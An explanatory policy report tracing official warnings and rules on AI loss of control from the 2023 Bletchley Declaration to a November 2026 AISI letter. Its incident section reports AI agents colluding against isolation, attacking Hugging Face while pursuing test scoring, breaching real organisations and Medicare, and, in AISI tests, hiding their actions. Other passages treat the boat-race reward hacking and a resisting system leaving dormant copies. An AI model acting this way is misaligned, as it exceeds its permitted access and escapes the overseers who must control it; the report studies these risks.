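British officials had described the danger much more clearly a week earlier. The UK government's *Frontier AI* is a discussion paper prepared for the summit, with comments from a panel of experts that included Bengio. It came out on 26 October, when Landi (2023) reported on it in *What are the benefits and risks of frontier AI?*

The discussion paper covered both passive loss of control, in which people hand over too many decisions, and active loss of control, in which a system reduces human control despite people trying to stop it. For the active kind, a system would need both the disposition and the ability to do this. The disposition could come from a malicious user's instructions or from an unintended goal learned in training, since keeping influence helps with many different goals.

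The officials listed early signs of ability in manipulation, hacking and the skills a system would need to copy itself across the internet. In one online study they cited, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that favoured one side, and afterwards agreed with that side considerably more often. The officials judged that existing systems were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of loss of control. They reported that many experts thought this very unlikely to happen, while many others thought that people could lose control permanently and catastrophically.

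They also warned, as the Declaration did not, that there might be "less time to prepare" if AI came to automate more of researchers' work, because very capable systems could then arrive sooner than expected. AI was already helping researchers to write code and produce training data.

The paper also weakens Samuel's reply to Wiener. A programmer in 1960 wrote out the machine's instructions, whereas developers of modern models specify only a learning process, which produces hundreds of billions of numbers that they cannot interpret.

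On the summit's first day, ministers, scientists and company representatives discussed loss of control in a session chaired by Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister. According to her summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the participants thought current systems were fairly easy to control, and were unsure whether anyone could ever build one that substantially escaped human oversight. But they could not rule out that a future system would threaten humanity's existence, and they said it might be appropriate for governments to restrict or even pause some frontier development in the near term.

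| | Declaration | Discussion paper | Teo's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger | "Unintended issues of control" | Loss of control, which could be permanent and catastrophic | Loss of control, which could threaten humanity's existence |
| How it could happen | Capabilities that nobody fully understands | People hand over control, or AI systems seek influence | Future systems plan and act more independently |
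| Likelihood | Not stated | Experts disagree, and many think it very low | Not a risk from current models, uncertain for later ones |
| Proposed response | Research, testing and national policies | More research | Testing, and possibly restrictions or a pause |

The discussion paper and the summaries, which described the danger most plainly, had the least authority. The British government said that the paper was not its policy, and it published the summaries only as the summit's chair. The other governments had agreed to neither.

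This was probably necessary to get so many signatures. On 2 November a smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies or laboratories agreed on the importance of working together to test new models, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not among them. Britain had limited that session to a selected group, so the shorter list does not prove that anyone refused, but it suggests that the group shrank quickly once discussion turned to practical matters.

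### How people received it

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at the University of Cambridge, welcomed the agreement the day it was announced. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) called the range of countries "tremendously heartening" and thought it showed more room for agreement than people usually supposed. But his group had found that the safety policies published by six leading companies the week before lacked important details. He wanted outsiders to oversee such policies, and said the real test would be whether countries cooperated on concrete steps.

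Others wanted binding rules. In *Science* in May 2024, shortly before the next summit, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and 22 colleagues called on governments to make companies show that their systems could not cause harm, and to be ready to license the most capable systems or halt their development. They judged progress since Bletchley insufficient, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*. They had published an earlier version of the paper a week before Bletchley, so proposals for firm rules were already available to the governments that met there.

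Their most useful idea was a set of policies that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed. Neustadt and Fineberg had wanted the same kind of trigger for the swine flu vaccine. Such a trigger lets a government prepare without first deciding whose forecast is right. But it depends on tests that can reliably detect a dangerous capability, and the British discussion paper had found no established standards for such tests.

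Some of the group's other evidence is weaker, such as its comparison of the new American AI Safety Institute's $10 million annual budget with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. The comparison shows that the government was spending little on AI safety, but it does not establish how much it should have spent, because the FDA employs thousands of people to regulate food and medicines that Americans use every day.

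A third group thought the summit had frightened people about the wrong things. Lewis Liu, who ran a software company, accused the signatories of "doom mongering" and told City A.M. that large AI companies had set the agenda to dominate policy. He feared that rules written around their concerns would stifle open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt and which many small companies rely on. Large companies do have an interest in rules that only they can afford to follow, but that interest does not change the chance of catastrophe, and the Declaration contained no rules.

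Elena Simperl, a computer scientist at King's College London, made a better objection. She was glad that China had taken part, but worried that governments were concentrating on frontier models while AI systems already in use did documented harm. Campaign groups, including the Algorithmic Justice League, signed a joint statement asking governments to put those harms first. The Declaration mentioned bias, privacy and fairness, but almost everything its signatories promised to do concerned frontier AI. Officials' time is limited, and a minister who spends a year on catastrophic risk has less time for an AI system that wrongly stops people's welfare payments.

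The Declaration prompted little costly action, so none of this makes it a false alarm like the swine flu programme. The main expense connected with Bletchley was a testing institute that would be useful even if nobody ever lost control of an AI system.

### Late, weak or unheeded?

About 32 months passed between the Declaration and July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Whether that was enough depends on the response. If a government needed 6 months to check the warning, 6 to decide, 15 to pass a law and 12 for companies to comply, the response would have taken 39 months, and the warning would have come seven months too late. A government that already had a testing institute and the legal power to issue safety rules might have checked and decided in 6 months, skipped the new law, and finished in 18. These figures are invented, but the difference between them is realistic,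 because Britain's pandemic bill, prepared in advance, became law in six days. A narrower measure, such as stricter isolation for agents that practise hacking, would have taken even less time.

The Hugging Face attack was also only a control incident, and nobody can yet show that the Declaration came too late to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. If the boat race of 2016 counts as the first credible signal, governments took about five years to give any official warning and seven to give a joint one. That is quick compared with Britain's regulation of asbestos, but AI was changing much faster. According to the discussion paper, the computing power used to train AI systems had grown 55 million times in a decade, or doubled about every five months. At that rate it would grow more than a hundredfold in 32 months. More computing power does not directly mean more danger, but a rule designed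 for the models of 2023 could easily be out of date before it took effect. Wiener had said that trouble arises whenever two operators on very different time scales have to act together, and this applies to a parliament and an AI laboratory.

The Bletchley Declaration was weak. Its signatories identified frontier AI as a concern and said its developers were responsible for safety, but they set no danger threshold, deadline or required action. A specific version might have said that any developer whose model could copy itself to an outside computer in a supervised test must stop training it and tell the government within two days. Governments could have argued about the details of such a rule, and anyone could later have checked whether a company had obeyed it.

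Defenders of the Bletchley Declaration can reply that a general statement had to come first, because countries that had never discussed the subject together could not agree on details in a few months. That is a fair account of how diplomacy works, and the Montreal Protocol also followed a convention that set no binding limits. But scientists could measure the ozone layer while governments negotiated, whereas nobody knows how many years governments have to reach an agreement on AI.

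The open letter of March 2023 is a better example of an unheeded warning than the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories did most of the little they had promised. The letter specified who should stop, what they should stop and for how long, but the laboratories carried on. It was less specific about the harm, giving no probability or date for a disaster. It also did not show that six months would be long enough to make the next models safe.

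A weak warning can be strengthened if someone adds the missing details in time. Donelan told the delegates at Bletchley that they would have two early chances to do this, six months later in South Korea and a year later in France.

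## From declaration to binding rules, November 2023 to June 2026

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The most specific promises after Bletchley came from companies. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to decide how much risk of severe harm from a model would be intolerable and to publish its policy before the next summit. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that threshold.

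Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, the commitments included a threshold, a deadline and a required action. But each company set its own threshold and judged for itself whether it had stayed below it, and missing the deadline carried no penalty. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, twenty companies had signed. That month METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with a published policy.

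Governments promised less. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed in Seoul to work on shared thresholds, and gave a model's ability to evade human oversight as an example of a severe risk. China did not join the agreement. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but by then France had other priorities and the United States had a new president.

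The French government called its meeting the AI Action Summit. The final statement was mainly about inclusion and sustainability, according to the House of Lords Library. About sixty countries signed it, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The British government gave almost the opposite reason, that the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

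The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, concentrated on who benefits from AI, while governments still had no shared thresholds. Influence's *February AI policy update* (2026) describes the sequence of summits as "from safety to action to impact" and cites Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, who thought including more countries was a strength but made it harder to focus. Most countries do not build frontier models and care more about getting access to them, so a summit that includes those countries will spend more time on access.

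### American rules

The quickest binding measure was the order President Biden had signed just before Bletchley. He based its reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry, so he did not need Congress. By the end of January 2024, the government was requiring developers to report safety test results for their most powerful models.

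The duty lasted less than a year. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had promised this in their 2024 platform, claiming that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Biden had acted alone, which shortened the response time to three months but also allowed his successor to undo the measure in a day.

California tried to pass a law instead. In August 2024 its legislature approved SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI and Meta opposed it.

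Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when small, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Newsom was right that size is a crude measure of danger, but that is a reason to add rules for small models rather than to leave the large ones without any.

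Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for a second bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for catastrophic risks and follow it. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It lists a model evading its developer's control as one possible cause. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

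SB 53 does not require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down, which were the parts of SB 1047 that would have helped most if a developer were losing control. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company that has to publish a plan. The law's main value is that the state will now receive reports that companies could previously keep to themselves, as Babcock & Wilcox did with Bert Dunn's memo.

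Even this law may not last. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Europe's duties and fines

The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use, such as screening job applicants, and contained almost nothing about models that can do many different things. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the European Parliament insisted on adding rules for such models.

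In November 2023, just after agreeing to the Bletchley Declaration, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for such models. They preferred codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany also hoped that their young companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, would catch up with the Americans. The negotiators agreed on binding rules in December anyway, but gave companies time to prepare.

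The Act took effect in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice explains how to comply and lists loss of control as one of four risks to assess. Stix and colleagues cite this code and SB 53 as evidence that lawmakers now take loss of control seriously.

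The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A year's grace is normal for a new regulation, and the Commission needed to hire people who could judge the companies' reports. But the process took more than five years from the first draft to the first possible fine.

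### The British bill

In June 2024 Britain's Labour Party promised in its manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won the election, and the King's Speech that July repeated the commitment. The House of Lords Library traces what happened next. In January 2025 the government said it would consult on the legislation and put AISI on a statutory footing. In March a minister said the government was still refining its proposals. In June The Guardian reported that ministers had dropped their plan for a short bill and wanted a more comprehensive one in the next session of Parliament. By December the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, was thinking about specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing bill".

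The government had still not published a bill in September 2026. Lord Leong gave the government's fullest explanation in a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He said that AI has many layers, from data centres to models to applications, and asked which of them a law should regulate. He thought a single bill covering everything would be very difficult to write, and he wanted evidence from academics and others first.

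His difficulty was real, but the government had created it. The manifesto had promised a law for only a handful of companies, but ministers widened the bill and then found it too broad. In February 2025 the Guardian had reported another reason, that ministers were delaying the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration. Both reasons could be true, and a government reluctant to annoy Washington has little incentive to settle a difficult question of scope.

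Habit probably contributed too. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), British governments had held since 2018 that existing regulators should police AI where people use it. That works for a system that reads medical scans, because the medicines regulator already checks such products, but no sector's regulator is responsible for a model that escapes from its developer's computers before anyone has put it to use. Ritchie and colleagues propose a new regulator for the most advanced AI development, with broad principles instead of detailed rules so that it can keep up with the technology.

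| Measure | Duties began | Months after Bletchley | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | January 2024 | 3 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 21 | Enforceable by fines since August 2026, month 33 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 26 | In force |
| British bill | – | – | Not published |

### How far the technology moved

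METR measures the progress of AI by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It gives skilled people a set of tasks, mostly in programming and related work, and times them. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. A simple version of the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a person needs for the task and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so METR calls h the model's 50 per cent time horizon. With h at 60 minutes and k at 1, a model would succeed at 80 per cent of tasks that take a person 15 minutes, and at 20 per cent of tasks that take four hours.

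GPT-4, released eight months before Bletchley, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at at least 16 hours.

The two figures are not strictly comparable. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and the GPT-4 figure comes from a table it published before the correction. More importantly, 16 hours is a minimum. METR considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody knows how much higher the true value is.

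Neither problem changes the overall trend. Horizons grew about 274-fold in three years, from 3.5 minutes to sixteen hours. That is just over eight doublings, or one every four and a half months. A 20 per cent error is about a third of one doubling. At that rate, horizons grew about sixfold in the year between Newsom's veto and his signature, and about sixfold again in the year before the Commission could issue fines.

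A long time horizon does not make a model dangerous, however. A model with a horizon of 16 hours fails half of the tasks of that length, and METR's tasks have clearer goals than most real work. In January 2026 the House of Lords Library reported that experts agreed current systems could not undermine human control. But AISI had found in December that some of the abilities a model would need to do so were improving.

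### MI5 and the House of Lords

On 16 October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, mentioned in his annual public speech a possible future threat from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He said he was choosing his words carefully to avoid scaremongering, and was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". But he thought it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm. The Independent reported that British spies had begun work on the problem.

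McCallum's warning was weak in that he gave no date, named no dangerous capability and asked nobody outside the security agencies to do anything. He may not have meant it to do more. It still had influence because a politician who quotes the head of MI5 is harder to dismiss than one who quotes a campaign group. Lord Fairfax built his question for the 8 January debate around McCallum's words. The campaign group ControlAI had helped him prepare his speech.

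Three weeks later the Lords debated whether the government should seek an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Lord Hunt, who opened the debate, quoted AISI's December warning that, in a worst case, unintended behaviour could lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Most speakers took the danger seriously but disagreed about the remedy. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Trump was president, and wanted companies to report what they were doing. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable, and suggested giving AISI legal powers to test models instead of relying on voluntary agreements. Lord Markham argued that superintelligent AI would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, and that even nuclear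 weapons had spread to North Korea. He said that if only Britain and its allies stopped, someone worse might build superintelligence first.

Markham's argument is strong against a one-sided moratorium, but Hunt had asked for an international one. Markham also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first will control it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said at Davos the week before that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. This suggests that competition is at least part of why companies don't slow down.

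Several peers looked for precedents. Lord Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol and claimed that every country had signed it within two years, but universal ratification took until 2009. Baroness Harding gave a better example, which she had raised earlier that month. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology. Her committee recommended that scientists should not keep embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, at a time when they could do so for only about two days.

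Parliament made the 14-day limit law in 1990, and scientists did not come close to reaching it until 2016. Among the cases of early warnings, it is rare for a limit to exist so long before anyone can break it. The limit did not prevent the research, and Hunt and Harding both argued that settled rules had helped British science. But a limit of 14 days is easy to check, and there is no agreed equivalent for AI.

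Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, said that AISI had tested more than 30 models in close collaboration with their developers, who had used the findings to strengthen safeguards. She called this the best way to proceed. Companies may well share more when they cooperate voluntarily than when they are inspected, but they can also refuse. In the same week, a minister declined to say when the promised consultation would begin. Clement-Jones had pointed out that the government had published neither a consultation nor a draft bill in 18 months, as Westminster Brief records.

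### The dispute over evidence

Newsom and the British ministers both said that new rules should wait for better evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early and waiting. Its first edition, in January 2025, described two partial solutions. Governments can set up early-warning systems that trigger agreed measures when new evidence appears, or require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

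In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell accepted that evidence is indispensable, but argued that too high a standard leads governments to neglect whole classes of risk. Companies decide what to disclose about their own models, and harms with a precedent are easier to measure than harms without one, so a lack of evidence may result more from who has looked for it than from a lack of danger. They pointed out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s had used the same demand for evidence to delay regulation.

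The comparison with tobacco shows that such demands can be a tactic, but it doesn't show that they are one in this case. Tobacco companies were hiding evidence of deaths that had already happened, whereas nobody has evidence of a catastrophic loss of control, because there hasn't been one. Casper and his colleagues are more convincing when they propose that the first rules produce evidence, for example by making companies register their most powerful models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. They listed 15 such measures and found that all seven jurisdictions they examined, including Britain, the United States and the EU, could do much more.

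Rishi Bommasani, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had argued for waiting in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They noted that researchers disagreed widely about the risks, so rules based on one group's fears could do harm without making anyone safer. They wanted governments to consider marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools. For example, a chatbot that explains how to grow a dangerous germ adds little risk if the same instructions are easy to find with a search engine.

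This is a good test for misuse. It is less useful for loss of control, because an AI system that evades its overseers has no older counterpart, so all of the risk is additional. Bommasani and colleagues also called for more transparency and monitoring, and for a plan, drawn up in advance, that matches possible findings about AI to possible policies. Such a plan would work much like an early-warning system with agreed triggers.

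The two sides therefore agree on much of what governments should do first, but disagree about what to do if the evidence remains limited. Bommasani's group would hold off on stricter rules, while Casper's would attribute the shortage of evidence partly to weak rules.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, brought the two positions together. Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes led the group, and Bommasani was one of the lead writers. They drew on historical cases, including tobacco and oil, where companies had known about the harm well before the public did, and concluded that the law should require disclosure, encourage outside checks and protect employees who speak up. They used the early internet, whose designers gave little thought to security, to show that early choices are hard to reverse, which is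 Collingridge's dilemma. They also argued that evidence does not have to mean observed harm, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do.

Like the "Late lessons" volumes, the report is based mainly on cases where the danger turned out to be real. Including a false alarm such as swine flu would have been useful. But this bias matters less for the measures the group recommended than for a ban. If fears of catastrophe prove groundless, a company that published its safety plans will have lost some staff time and perhaps some trade secrets.

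The British position is harder to defend. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that the government would legislate "on the basis of evidence where any serious gaps exist". But a law giving AISI a right of access to companies' models would help produce that evidence.

Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. If a careful study takes a year, the newest models when it is published will have time horizons about six times as long as those of the models it tested. Some findings will still hold, but those about what models cannot yet do are the most likely to be outdated.

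A more pessimistic view is that argument alone will not bring strong rules before a disaster does. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) notes that durable international regimes are more often "forged in the wake of systemic failure", as the nuclear safety agreements were after Chernobyl and the bank capital rules were after 2008. It suggests that an AI crisis might create a narrow opening for cooperation. This is a fair reading of history, although Warnock's rule and the Montreal Protocol are exceptions. But relying on a crisis to bring rules works only if people can recover from the first one, which might be possible after a control incident but not after a permanent loss of control.

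### Readiness for an emergency

Governments that had not passed laws to prevent a loss of control could still have prepared to respond to one. The British government commissioned the research organisation RAND to study this. The resulting report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025), found no common framework for analysing loss of control, no agreement on the best warning signs, and no clear threshold at which an incident should set off an emergency response. Detection depended mostly on the developers' own tests, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use.

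RAND also ran an exercise four times in which participants played the American president's national security team during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted completely different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system, so they needed to know quickly who was responsible. Many of them thought that current capabilities were insufficient, and that if the attacker was a rogue agent that had already spread so widely, an effective response might be nearly impossible. The exercise shows what participants found difficult in an invented scenario, not how a government would perform, though a real team could not expect to have the situation explained to it as these participants did.

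Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France had similar trouble in exercises that RAND ran with AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, which is misuse rather than loss of control. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model. Acting against the company was awkward because the state had publicly backed it.

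In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Ross Gruetzemacher argues that most research is about preventing loss of control and very little is about what to do afterwards. He offers a plan for responding, which distinguishes accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, from cases in which a system actively resists control. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. These cut the response time to almost nothing because they act without waiting for someone to decide.

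Under Gruetzemacher's plan for a system that resists control, people would authorise measures step by step, from isolating a few computers to shutting down networks and, at the extreme, the power supply. He warns that the system might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices, which could become active again if the network is restored too early. Cutting the power would also endanger people on life support and disrupt supplies of food and medicine. He therefore wants governments to make hospitals and supply chains better able to survive a shutdown, partly so that leaders will be willing to order one. The measures are untested, but backup power and food reserves would be useful in other disasters.

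China had at least listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics in its national emergency plan of February 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Listing a risk does not show that anyone has practised a response to it, as Britain's experience with pandemic planning illustrates.

British ministers had trouble describing their own preparations. In February 2026 the government was asked in a written question what mechanisms coordinated preparedness for loss of control across departments. Narayan replied with four paragraphs about AISI's research and the government's approach to legislation, but named no such mechanism. Another question, submitted the same day, was how his department defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. He answered with the same four paragraphs, word for word, which contain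 no definition (both answers are in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded that the government lacked the legal powers it needed to intervene in an AI crisis, according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. In June 2026 an MP told the House of Commons that there was still "no big red button" for shutting down a dangerous data centre (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). The MP had proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would allow such a shutdown when things went wrong or "where there is sufficient evidence that things will go wrong", though ministers would still have to decide how much evidence was sufficient.

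## Control incidents and new official warnings, July to December 2026

Within weeks of that exchange about data centres, AI agents had broken into a real company. More incidents came to light over the summer, and by the end of November the British prime minister had publicly warned that AI could outrun human control. People did not permanently lose the ability to stop the agents in any of the known incidents, but it sometimes took months for anyone outside the developer to learn of one.

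### How the incidents came to light

From 11 to 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought these agents were mainly seeking information about how the test was scored. The AI that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game in 2016 had also pursued points in an unintended way, but it could act only within the game.

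Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company did not work out until 20 July, four days later, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. It then moved to contain them.

According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest of them in April. There was also a long delay after AI agents reportedly gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The Australian government reportedly heard about this on 10 September.

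OpenAI was much quicker to report an incident in September. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes how an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, and OpenAI had reported it by 25 September.

| Incident | When it happened | Who knew, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
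| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI knew its role on 20 July | Up to 5 days and 9 days from the start |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | The public on 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Access to Medicare | 18 June | The Australian government on 10 September | 84 days, if both dates are right |
| Access to a chatbot | 20 September | The public by 25 September | Up to 5 days |

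These delays include both the time a developer takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to tell someone. Only better monitoring can shorten the first. California's 15-day reporting limit applies to the second, because it starts when a company discovers an incident. The limit would shorten a delay like the Australian one if the developer had known since June, but not if the developer had found out in September.

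The table probably makes detection look better than it is, because it can only include incidents that somebody found. An agent that entered a system in April and left no obvious trace would not appear in it.

In AISI's own tests, too, models attempted cyberattacks, created fake identities and hid what they were doing, all without instructions to do so, according to Eastern Eye. AISI can catch such behaviour only in models it is allowed to test, and in September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, as AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* recounts.

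### Parliament and the White House

In a letter dated 4 September and published by UK Parliament, the chair of the Commons science committee asked the AI minister what companies had to report after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Three days later another Commons committee complained that its July request to meet AISI had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had by then offered a date, but the committee's members would be away.

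That second committee published Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. It listed ten gaps in Britain's protections, including:

- no legal right for officials to examine models;
- no independent check on companies' safety claims;
- no duty to report incidents;
- no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

The committee praised AISI's expertise but pointed out that it is not a regulator. If AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, nothing obliges the company to act. The committee also noted that most leading developers are based in the United States or China, beyond Britain's reach. The warning was far more specific than the Bletchley Declaration because it listed the missing powers and told the government to supply them.

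In May the Trump administration was considering vetting AI models under rules that resembled AISI's approach, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). By mid-September Trump had rejected guardrails for AI and said that the only one it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Axios reported. On 29 September he and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House accord. It provides for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

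The accord goes further than the Seoul commitments in one way: it uses outside auditors, while the Seoul commitments let each company judge its own performance. An outside auditor could find problems that a company would rather not publish, but the company can ignore the findings without penalty.

On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents. The channel is useful because it does not require them to agree on any limits. It could stop either government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. Participants in RAND's exercises disagreed about which of the two they were facing. However, a government can only pass on what it knows, so the channel will help very little if a company takes 84 days to tell its own government about an incident.

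### The AISI letter of 29 November

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI), signed its four-page letter to Burnham, and the government published it the next day. The letter is about one route to losing control of AI, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

The letter draws on three years of AISI's own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations, according to Inc. Russia. The share of Anthropic's research tasks in which its Claude models did the main part of the work, under human supervision, rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. AI already contributed substantially to more than 90 per cent of the research, although Anthropic had recorded no case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously.

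According to OpenAI, the agents managed by its average researcher did about half an eight-hour day's work each day at the start of the year, and have since come to do almost six full days' work each day. In September, the agents' computing would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers.

These figures help explain why AISI worries even about partial automation. Six working days of eight hours come to 48 hours of agent work. A researcher who did nothing all day except check it would have

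8 hours / 48 hours = 1/6,

or ten minutes for each hour of work. At the start of the year the same researcher could have spent two hours on each. Checking is often quicker than doing, and not every line needs a person to read it. But AISI expects companies to hand more of the checking to other AI systems as the volume grows, and an error those systems miss could carry over into the next generation of models. Wiener's bottle factory had the same weakness, an owner who could stop the machines but learned too slowly that he needed to.

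AISI is also concerned about secrecy. Companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. Officials who wait for a public release would then be studying models when the companies already had better ones.

The Straits Times reported that AISI told Burnham that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", and that there was "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Progress could speed up substantially as early as 2027, but AISI does not know when this will happen or how large the increase will be. It says progress might be slow because there are too few chips and too little new training data, and because models cannot interpret ambiguous results by themselves.

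AISI also acknowledged that many of its figures come from developers' internal assessments, which is a weakness. Anthropic, for example, has said that it used its own models to rate how much of its research Claude led. That share rose at least 26-fold in six months, to 26 per cent, but it cannot keep rising at that rate, because even a fourfold rise would take it past 100 per cent. The last tasks that people hand over may also be the hardest to automate.

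The letter offers only voluntary standards, which AISI planned to publish in draft within weeks. They would cover how companies monitor their most advanced models, how open companies are about automated research, and how they manage risk. They could replace the limits that developers now set for themselves, but outsiders could check compliance only if companies let them in.

### Burnham's plan and a year's wait

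Burnham presented AISI's conclusion to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of parliament, on 30 November. He called for an international agreement on four points, listed in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of criminals.

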